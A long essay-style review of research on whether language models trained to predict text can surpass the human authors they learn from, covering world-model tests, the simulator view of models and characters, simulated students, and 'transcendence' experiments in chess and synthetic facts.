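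Arithmetic on a seven-hour clock illustrates the method. Dividing successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions in this list, second and third, to get the fifth. The fifth number is 5, which is correct because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. Nobody has shown that anything comparable underlies the heuristics in Llama 3.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both shortcuts and general procedures. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it produced "Austin". Replacing its representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which wouldn't happen if the model had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible rhyme word,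 such as "rabbit", before starting the second line, and when the researchers suppressed this word, it wrote a line with a different ending. Its addition looked more like a set of heuristics, with one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another finding the last digit.

The examples were selected, and the model had been trained further after learning to predict text, so we can't infer from them how much of its behaviour works this way or how much of it came from prediction training. But they show that a model can carry out an intermediate step or prepare for a later word without writing anything down. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point that a model has to account for writers' hidden planning in a fixed number of layers.

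*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, goes further and says that current models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", though it accepts that earlier models often did. Its main evidence concerns the nested structure of sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". The paper cites behavioural tests and experiments in which researchers altered models' internal representations. Grammar is a favourable case, though, because models get practice at it from almost every sentence they train on.

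### Finding a route without a coherent map

Researchers can also test whether a model's behaviour fits one consistent picture of the world behind its training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". A network trained on the shortest routes proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

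Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program tracks the state of the board. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players drop discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't track the board at all.

They therefore tested whether the network treated two routes as equivalent when both led to the same intersection and had the same destination, since the same continuations are then legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.10. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they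 added errors at the same rate to correct routes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The missing map mattered when the researchers introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
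|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The variety of the training data probably mattered more than the size of the network, since efficient routes rarely show how to continue after a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks was much larger than the one trained on shortest routes, and it was trained on far more data. But the network trained on nearly shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network, and it also failed on detours. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on random legal games had a much more consistent picture of the board than one trained on championship games.

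### Predicting orbits without gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained one on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions.

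Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the network's predictions followed cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. It found a different meaningless formula for each of four other samples. When the program was applied to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

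However, the orbits could be predicted without Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Kepler's laws would have been enough. The force test can't show whether the network had found something like Kepler's laws, which would also be a general procedure. But it counts against the hope that accurate prediction automatically leads to the deeper theory. In the earlier example of Brahe's tables, a predictor had reason to find the ellipse but not necessarily the force behind it.

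Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten force values and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models had certainly read about Newton's law. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out as well as apply the law.

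The researchers took a network trained to predict Othello moves and trained it to reconstruct the board from the moves. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. Prediction training had taught it the distinctions that affect which moves are legal, but not many of the others. This incomplete knowledge was still useful. After training to judge which colour had more pieces, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

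### Equal loss and different behaviour

We could not tell from a model's loss which kind of method it uses, even if the loss were perfect. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* by training networks on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the networks openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule. A network could still follow the first rule by adding two b's.

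Training places no constraint on what a network does here, because the divergence is an average over the contexts that occur in the text:

divergence = Σ (frequency of the context) · (divergence of the next-token probabilities in that context)

A context that never occurs has a frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. After ordinary training, networks matched the numbers in 43.7% of cases. Other networks, trained with additional examples that encouraged or discouraged matching, reached the same loss on normal strings but behaved very differently on the unusual openings.

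Almost any context could occur in natural text, but many are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result. They showed that, for an idealized kind of text, a predictor can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the true distribution and still fail to learn from examples in the prompt, even though doing so would improve its predictions. A scaling law for loss therefore can't predict whether a model will cope with unfamiliar problems, because that also depends on which of many equally good predictors the architecture and training method tend to produce. The 43.7% score is mildly encouraging, because untrained networks scored zero and the loss didn't reward extending the rule.

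### Gwern's proposal for a different kind of training

Gwern suspects that current training methods tend to produce the wrong kind of predictor. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he asks why neural networks are "smart in such stupid ways" while brains are "stupid but in smart ways". Networks remember a lot, but tiny changes to an input can still fool them.

His answer is that brains have far more connections than they need and learn in very large steps from a small but varied set of experiences. He compares GPT-3's roughly 0.1 trillion parameters with a very loose estimate of 100 trillion for the brain. Large steps would make it hard for a network to settle into a solution that depends on finely tuned, memorized details, and could instead "catapult" it into a region where solutions generalize well. Such a network would memorize little and perform badly until late in training. He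 thinks today's language models, by contrast, learn in a way that favours broad memory over generalization.

Gwern suggests testing the idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises to high values. He would then test the models on difficult arithmetic and on images designed to mislead them. He gives the proposal a confidence rating of "unlikely".

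Nanda and colleagues' network is a partial parallel, because it also performed poorly on new pairs until late in training. But it improved by going over a few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas Gwern wants few steps and varied data. If he is right, today's models learn shortcuts because of how developers train them, and the same prediction task could produce models that generalize much better.

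### Whether enough shortcuts could match people

If language models consist mostly of shortcuts, they might stay below human level, because new situations far outnumber the rules in any list. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that models extrapolate from their training data, and that the prompt determines which part of it they use. They agree that this goes well beyond repetition. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, although 11 is the far more common continuation. But they don't expect more training to increase this ability without limit, and they don't regard it as the kind of reasoning that lets people apply what they know to unfamiliar things.

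Their evidence includes puzzles about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. People solved 78% of them, while GPT-4 solved at most 36%. When the experimenters replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4's success rate fell to 2% or less, although the structure of the puzzles hadn't changed. The Manhattan detours exposed a similar weakness. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its scores can't establish a limit on later ones. But comparing a familiar puzzle with its disguised version is still a good test, because a general procedure should work on both.

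Shortcuts could also match or exceed people. Rules can combine in ways that never appeared in training, as when three simple ones picked out a single answer from 1,000. People also rely on rules of thumb, so a model doesn't need perfect procedures to equal them. Shortcuts could also give a model its advantage in breadth over human specialists. In routine work, where new cases resemble old ones, a large enough collection of shortcuts could outperform any expert. The network trained on taxi routes found the shortest path across Manhattan almost every time, as long as nothing went wrong.

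Shortcuts can also become parts of a general procedure. Pupils memorize the sums of single digits, then use them on paper to add numbers of any length. A language model can do something similar by writing out steps and reading them back, if its small rules are reliable enough and it has learned which steps to write. Human text contains many such procedures. Finding better ones may depend on training that rewards correct answers, not on prediction alone.

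There is no general reason a collection of shortcuts must stay below human level, but it is likely to do worst on problems with an unfamiliar structure. Researchers could measure this weakness by giving base models of increasing size both ordinary and disguised versions of the same puzzles. If scores on the ordinary version rose while the gap between the two scores stayed wide, the larger models would mainly have learned more shortcuts. If the gap closed, they would probably have learned something closer to a general procedure. Researchers should also test people on both versions, since people may find the disguised puzzles harder too.

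## What the model can do and what the characters it writes can do

A model that fails a puzzle may lack the right procedure, or it may have the procedure but not use it because the text it is continuing seems to come from someone who would get the puzzle wrong. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) therefore distinguishes the model from the characters it writes. The model is a fixed rule that turns any text into probabilities for the next token. A character exists only within a particular text and has its own knowledge, aims and mistakes. The same network can write both sides of a quarrel, and a character may disappear when the scene changes.

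janus compared the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics have governed every movement of the pen, but nobody concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course. Another student may pass under the same laws. People do draw this kind of conclusion about language models after trying a single prompt. janus quoted a user who got the correct answer from GPT-3 by asking it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself".

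The comparison is imperfect because a network's weights contain facts and procedures that its characters draw on, whereas the laws of physics don't contain the answers to exam questions. In janus's account, the model's power therefore sets an upper limit on how capable a character can be, but no lower limit.

### An actress who plays your mistakes

A character can be any amount less capable than the model that writes it, as the actress in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* illustrates. She can play someone who makes arithmetic mistakes without being prone to them herself, so her performance reflects that person's arithmetic ability rather than her own.

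Kulveit's reply, that the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the faulty procedure, limits what we can infer from this. An actress who had learned only your faulty method could play you as well as one who also knew the correct method. Her mistakes on stage therefore don't show whether she knows better, and we have to see her in other roles. A language model's training text includes many other roles, such as teachers who correct the pupils. A model that had learned only the faulty method would predict the teachers badly.

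### One equation, three writers

Suppose a model has to continue "2(x + 4) = 20, so x =". The right answer is 6. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in the bracket gets 2x + 4 = 20 and writes 8. Let writers with the sound method write 6 in 98% of cases and 8 in 1%, and let writers with the faulty method write 8 in 90% of cases and 6 in 5%. A good predictor estimates from the context which kind of writer it is dealing with, and averages:

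P(answer) = P(sound method) · P(answer | sound method) + P(faulty method) · P(answer | faulty method)

If the previous line in a weak pupil's exercise book expands 5(x + 1) as 5x + 1, the next line might be 90% likely to use the same faulty method. In a teacher's answer key, that method might be 1% likely. In an anonymous forum post that begins "As an expert in algebra", it might be 10% likely, because people who call themselves experts are sometimes wrong.

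| Apparent writer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pupil | 14% | 81% |
| Teacher | 97% | 2% |
| Unnamed expert | 89% | 10% |

The weights are the same in every row. The model strongly favours 6 in the answer key, so it must either have memorized this equation or have a way to solve it. In the exercise book it will still usually write 8, and training rewards this. If the pupil did write 8, the model's loss is 0.21 nats, compared with about 4 nats if it had used the teacher's probabilities.

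If the model can't solve an equation, it may still detect that an expert is writing and reproduce the expert's confident style, but it can't predict which answer the expert would give. If it assigns equal probability to 100 possible answers, the expert it writes will be right about once in 100 attempts. Calling the expert a genius may improve the prose, but it can't give the model a method for solving the equation.

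### Food at the end of the maze

nost drew a lesson for testing from the fact that a predictor has to work out which abilities a writer lacks. To find out what a mouse can do, a researcher puts food at the end of a maze, and the mouse uses whatever abilities it has to get there. A prompt gives a language model no comparable reason to do its best. nost's name for tests that do is "ecological evaluation". A researcher can train the model further on the task, for example, or connect it to a program that earns rewards and needs the model to understand text.

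Without such a test, small details of a prompt can matter a lot. Adding a solved example usually helps, but nost describes translation experiments by janus in which one example was sometimes worse than none. The model seemed to treat the example's content as relevant to the new sentence, as if both came from the same passage.

Further training may teach the ability that the researcher wanted to measure. nost doubted that this mattered much in practice, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full training by adjusting only a network's bias terms, the constants it adds at each layer. nost saw this as strengthening or weakening existing patterns. The amount of training also matters. The answers to 100 four-option questions contain at most 200 bits of information, so if training on those answers alone greatly improves a model's score on new questions across a whole subject, the model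 probably knew most of the subject already. If it had trained on a million worked solutions instead, we couldn't tell whether it already knew the subject or learned it from them.

People can also make a model look more capable than it is. Someone who tries dozens of prompts and keeps the best one is using their own knowledge of the task, so nost attributed the result to the person and the machine together. On a problem nobody has solved, users may not be able to improve their prompts this way, because they can't tell which prompt gave the right answer.

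### What a change of role does to the score

In an early set of experiments, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) changed only the role in the prompt, adding phrases such as "If you were a high school computer science expert" to questions from the MMLU exam. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, did best as an expert in the subject of the question, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field.

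The effect was much larger when the researchers asked ChatGPT to describe 196 kinds of car as a person of a given age. They removed the cars' names from the descriptions and gave them to a program that matches text with photographs. The program identified about 4% of the cars from the descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% from those it wrote as a 20-year-old. ChatGPT's weights were the same in both cases, so a tester who had seen only the two-year-old's descriptions would have badly underestimated how well the model could describe cars.

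The role also affected behaviour in a game in which the model chose ten times between two options with unknown rewards. Vicuna's earnings rose with the age of the character it impersonated, up to 20, and did not change significantly from 20 to 60. It explored more when impersonating younger characters, as children do in psychological experiments. Some of the other effects look like stereotypes from the training text. ChatGPT described cars better when impersonating a man than a woman, although changing the gender in the prompt adds no information about cars.

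The expert role didn't help on every task. In high school macroeconomics, Vicuna scored close to random guessing even when playing an expert in that subject. Salewski and colleagues suggest that a role makes little difference when the model can't do the task well in any role. This fits the example of the unsolvable equation.

Both models are old and had received further training as assistants, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models or to base models. But the experiments establish that a model's score depends on the role it is playing. A claim that a model has reached a ceiling therefore needs evidence that its score stays low across many roles and after some further training on the task.

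### How well models play weak pupils

Developers of teaching software have tried to make models imitate weak pupils, for use in testing exam questions and training teachers. The results are mixed, and many models are too capable to do this well. This suggests that models don't always drop to the level of the people they imitate.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a national test in American schools. To compare models with pupils, they used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

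P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question. The researchers set the average pupil's ability to zero and estimated b from the share of pupils who answered correctly. If 80% did, b is −1.39, and the formula gives the average pupil an 80% chance of answering correctly. They converted each model's ability into a percentile, so a model that matched the average pupil would be at the 50th percentile.

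| Model and test | Percentile without a role | Percentile as an average pupil |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, mathematics, grade 8 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics, grade 4 | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics, grade 8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading, grade 4 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

OpenAI's o3-mini hardly changed, while Qwen2.5-7B did far worse than the pupil it was supposed to play. No combination of model and prompt closely matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

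Part of the excess ability may come from how the researchers ran the test. They set the temperature to 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose 60% of pupils get each question right. A perfect predictor of an average pupil gives each right answer a probability of 60%, so at temperature 0 it answers every question correctly. The researchers introduced a similar flaw in their most detailed prompt by asking for the correct answer whenever an average pupil would probably find it. A fairer test would draw answers at random according to the model's probabilities.

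Predicting a particular wrong answer seems harder for models than solving the problem. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), one model solved 92.4% of a set of mathematics questions but predicted students' incorrect answers only 66.3% of the time. For another model, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%. This agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that predicting an error can take more skill than avoiding it. Some of the difference may be unavoidable, though, since students with the same misconception don't always give the same wrong answer.

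### Pupils who give up their mistakes too easily

A real misconception also has to persist through a conversation. An explanation of borrowing should help the earlier pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, but "That's not right, try again" or advice about a different mistake should usually not be enough.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models these three kinds of feedback. They measured how often a model switched to the right answer after feedback on the real misconception (F₁), on a different one (F₂), and with no explanation at all (F₃), and combined the results into a score:

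selectivity = F₁ − ½(F₂ + F₃)

A perfect simulated pupil would score 1. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-80B-Thinking switched in 96%, 95% and 95% of cases, for a score of 0.01. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, switched in 73%, 68% and 59% of cases and scored 0.09. The researchers conclude that the models respond to any correction by dropping the pupil's belief and solving the problem themselves.

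They also report that more capable models are less selective. That finding is weaker than it looks, because they measured capability by F₃, which the selectivity formula subtracts, so a high F₃ automatically lowers the score. The prompts also gave the models the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so a model had to guess which belief to keep. Even so, a model isn't convincing as a pupil if it finds the right answer 95% of the time after being told only that the first one was wrong.

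Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, gave their simulated pupils detailed profiles of what they knew and which mistakes they made. They examined 130 conversations with human teachers in which the pupils had departed from their profiles. In the two mathematics scenarios and one science scenario, 36.5% to 66.9% of the departures were knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had.

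The researchers then tested five model configurations in the situations where a pupil had shown too much ability. In the subtraction scenario, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again in 61.7% of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70–90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. These rates don't measure how often the model slips in general, because the researchers chose situations where it had already slipped. More capable models mostly kept to the profile better, which contrasts with the result Do and colleagues reported. The detailed profiles may explain the difference, since a capable model can follow a precise description of a pupil more easily than it can infer one from a single wrong answer.

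Models do better when they only have to produce a plausible mistake once. In Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026), *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts who didn't know the source of each program found the models' errors functionally indistinguishable from students' errors. But on problems that students struggled with more, the models' errors became more varied and less like students'. *StudentSim* (2026) summarizes other work in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

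These results count against the idea that a model must share the limits of whoever it imitates. When the assistants failed at playing a pupil, they often did so by performing too well. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether models are limited to the level of the *best* human authors, because school problems don't require superhuman ability. The models had also been through later stages of training, which reward correct and helpful answers.

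### The assistant is a character too

janus's essay left open how later training changes a simulator. One common view is that it makes a single character the default. Preference alignment favours responses that sound helpful, honest and well informed, until the model writes as that kind of assistant unless the prompt strongly suggests someone else.

On this view, an assistant's statements about its own abilities are also part of the character the model writes. If developers train the assistant to say it can't do something, it will say so whether or not the network can do it. We therefore can't establish the model's limits by asking it.

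Models' difficulty in playing weak students fits this view. According to *StudentSim*, a capable model's habits of reasoning and helping override the description of a weaker learner. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that developers should specify exactly what a simulated student knows, how the student's errors arise and how teaching changes them.

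Training can also make a model better at playing a different character. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 7,000 examples of pupils who changed their minds only after relevant feedback. Its selectivity on arithmetic rose by 0.555, from almost zero. This model has only 4 billion parameters, so the larger models probably failed to play a consistent pupil because of their training and prompts rather than a lack of capacity.

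A fixed assistant character makes tests of ability more reliable in one respect, because an assistant normally tries to answer, while a base model may continue an exam paper as a student who fails it. Higher scores after assistant training can therefore come from a better choice of character, new ability, or both. To separate these, researchers could give the base model many different prompts and a little training on the format of the test. If it then matched the assistant's scores, the assistant training had mainly chosen a character. If it still scored lower, that training had probably added ability, perhaps through rewards for correct answers.

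The same comparison would help explain the results with simulated pupils. A base model might play a weak pupil more faithfully than the assistant made from it, because prediction training doesn't favour right answers over the answers people actually gave.

### Does the useful thinking come through the imitation?

A model may reach its best answer through something the network worked out in order to predict the text, or by writing the steps a person would write and following them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano proposed comparing the two by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to write a person thinking step by step about what will happen. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people follow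 them.

Christiano expected direct prediction to be better in some ways, because models have picked up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. He expected written reasoning to be better in other ways, and considered it the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks. A near-perfect predictor would gain nothing from copying human reasoning steps except a tiny amount of extra computation.

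With current models, a forecast made after a person's reasoning might improve because of the extra passes through the network rather than the reasoning itself. A fair test would need at least three conditions: a direct forecast, a forecast after meaningless text of the same length, and a forecast after a person's reasoning. The events would have to happen after the model's training ended, or the model might remember them.

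The loss can serve as the score. If the model gives an event a probability of 60% when it answers directly and 80% after writing the reasoning, and the event happens, its loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22 nats. A reckless forecaster can be lucky on one event, so the researchers would average over hundreds.

Researchers would also have to check that the written reasoning produces the forecast. Do and colleagues found that some models, particularly stronger ones, could write a coherent explanation based on a pupil's misconception and then stop following it as soon as the teacher replied. In a forecasting test, researchers could reverse one important step in the analyst's reasoning and see whether the forecast changed accordingly. If it didn't, the reasoning probably didn't produce the forecast.

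Reasoning can also weaken an imitation. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort. With high effort, the model did slightly better on isolated questions but broke the pupil's profile slightly more often in conversations, perhaps because it reasons with its own abilities before it writes the pupil's words. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and GPT-5.5 isn't a pure text predictor, so the results can't show where a base model's reasoning comes from.

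If written human reasoning clearly beat direct forecasts, that would give some support to the idea of a ceiling, because it would mean that the model depends on methods people have already put into words. The support would be limited, since a model can apply those methods faster and with far more facts than any one person. If direct forecasts won, that would suggest the network had found regularities no author had written down. Christiano's account of the limit implies that direct forecasts catch up as the loss falls, and researchers could check this by repeating the test with base models of increasing size.

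## Whether a model can outperform every author it learned from

Researchers can test for a ceiling directly by controlling who writes the training text, training a model to predict it, and comparing the model with the best of those authors. The result depends on what the model has to beat. A model that knows both law and medicine can beat any single author on a broad exam, because no author knows everything. Beating the best lawyer at law and the best doctor at medicine is harder. To go beyond all human knowledge, a model would have to find something that nobody knew when the text was written.

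### Voting among authors

Suppose three authors answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right on 64.8%.

A model that fits their answers perfectly learns what share of the authors gave each answer. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it gives each answer in that proportion and is right 60% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it always gives the majority's answer, so it is right 64.8% of the time and beats all three authors. With 101 such authors, it would be right about 98% of the time.

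Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. They assume that several experts face the same questions, that each expert is equally likely to answer any of them, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. With k experts, the model's probabilities are then the average of theirs:

P(answer | question) = (1/k) · Σ Pᵢ(answer | question), summed over the experts

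At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best one. For example, a model trained on experts who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time is right 60% of the time. Millidge was correct, in this setting, that a model that faithfully copies its training text is no better than that text.

Lowering the temperature can change this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most probable answer would score higher on average than that expert. This condition fails if the three authors always make the same mistakes, because the majority is then right only 60% of the time. It also fails if each author is right only 40% of the time, because the majority is then right on 35.2% of the questions.

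The researchers proved that the condition holds in two simple cases. One is a single expert who makes random mistakes. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, plays the best one two thirds of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30. The player then chooses the best move 67.8% of the time and each of the others 1.1% of the time. A model that learned from this player and always plays the most probable move never makes a mistake, even though the player often does.

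A model can also outperform every author it learned from when the authors are specialists who guess outside their own fields. Suppose three specialists each know a different third of the subject and guess among four options on the rest, so each is right half the time. On every question, the right answer has an average probability of (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = 50%, and each wrong answer has about 17%, so a model that learns these averages and picks the most probable answer is always right.

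### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They collected about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models processed each game one character at a time, as a list of moves followed by the result. Their training data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

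Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first model, that is an advantage of about 500 points over the best players in its training data, which means scoring about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the best players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating even at low temperatures.

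Low temperatures helped mostly by preventing blunders. The researchers used Stockfish to judge the moves of the model trained on the weakest players. On average, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for many moves and then lose with one bad move. If different players blunder in different places, the most probable move is usually not a blunder.

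The researchers explain the failure at 1500 by noting that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. A vote can't correct a weakness that most voters share. However, the two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so the limit may come from the small network or from playing without a board. Training the same network on games between much stronger players would help distinguish these explanations.

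The experiment shows that a model can beat the best author it learned from when all the authors are weak, but it doesn't show that a model can beat the best human players. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

A vote also requires answers that can be counted. After about 15 moves, almost every chess position is new, so the model has no record of how others played it and has to rely on similar positions. Long texts are even harder to count, because two correct proofs may not share a single sentence. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't find the conclusion that most authors would reach. One remedy is to sample many solutions from the model and count their final answers.

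### Choosing the right expert

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two other ways a model can outperform the authors it learned from. It can answer each question as the people who know the subject would, and it can combine knowledge that is spread across different people. They tested both, along with voting, using facts about an artificial world.

The researchers took a network of facts based on Wikidata and replaced its names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. Each simulated expert had its own version of the network, in which some facts were right and others named the wrong person, country or occupation. A program wrote paragraphs from each expert's version, with sentences of the form "The [relation] of [one name] is [another name]". The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs and tested how many of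 the true facts it could complete.

With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero. The correct answer could be the most common one even when only a fifth of the experts gave it, because their mistakes were spread over many different names. At a temperature of 1, the model scored close to the experts' level.

Real people often share a misconception, so the most common belief may be wrong. But a model learns from what people write, and experts usually write more about their own fields. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each field's specialist wrote 80% of the text about it, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 scores

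0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The model beats both authors without a lower temperature. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. The model would score 70% if the lawyer and the cryptographer had written equally often about both fields, and only 58% if each had written mostly about the other's field.

Abreu and colleagues derived the general condition for two experts, a and b. Let r be an expert's expected score on a question and g the probability that this expert wrote the answer. The model can beat both only if, averaged over the test questions,

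(rₐ − r_b) · (gₐ − g_b) > 0

In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both fields.

To test this, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of them. With enough experts, the model answered nearly everything correctly. It benefited from the experts knowing different subjects, and it did better the more they kept to writing about what they knew.

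This is the best-supported way for a model to outperform any one author, but it doesn't make the model better than the best specialist in a field.

### Combining what different experts know

Suppose one expert knows that Orla Venn was born in Tarsk, and another knows that Tarsk lies on the river Ume. Neither can name the river in Orla Venn's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might be able to. Abreu and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 all the experts' facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that one expert could work out alone. They then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from different experts.

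| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcut based on which names occur together | 20% |
| Training on single facts and two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts reworded in various ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate fact before answering | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so it failed mainly at combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Rewording the single facts helped slightly, but doing the same to the two-step examples made no difference. Writing out the intermediate fact helped most because it splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer.

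Anthropic's researchers had seen Claude 3.5 Haiku combine facts internally in a similar way, going from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, Austin. But Abreu and colleagues also cite work in which larger models were no better at combining facts they already knew. Scale may therefore help models learn facts more than it helps them combine those facts.

The correct answers go only slightly beyond what any expert in the experiment knew, since the two experts could have found them in a short conversation. Combining facts may still be valuable in real science, where nobody can read everything relevant to a problem. The researchers say that their three routes leave out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that isn't made up of the experts' abilities.

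### Asking for a better outcome

A model might also do better than its authors if a user asks for an unusually good result. The chess models read the result of a game only after the last move, so the experiment didn't test this. As Tom Shlomi pointed out, records that named the winner first would let a user ask for stronger play with the heading "White wins". The full form of Bayes' rule shows how much this can help:

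P(move | White wins) = P(move) · P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

No move can win more than 100% of the time, so the heading multiplies a move's probability by at most 1/P(White wins). If White wins half of the games from a position, the probability of a move can at most double. Here is an invented example with three possible moves:

| Move | Probability without the heading | Chance of winning | Probability with the heading |
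|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Good | 29.9% | 70% | 37.4% |
| Brilliant | 0.1% | 95% | 0.17% |

The model will still almost never play the brilliant move, and a low temperature makes it even less likely to, because the ordinary move is the most probable. A program could instead divide each move's probability with the heading by its probability without it. This ratio is 1.7 for the brilliant move, 1.25 for the good move and 0.9 for the ordinary one. It is proportional to the chance of winning, so the move with the highest ratio would be the best one.

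This works only if the model's estimates are accurate for moves that people hardly ever play, which are the moves it has the fewest examples of. If the records include similar sacrifices that succeeded in other positions, the model may correctly predict that this one will too. If nobody has tried anything similar, the records contain no information about how often the sacrifice wins, and the model has to estimate that some other way.

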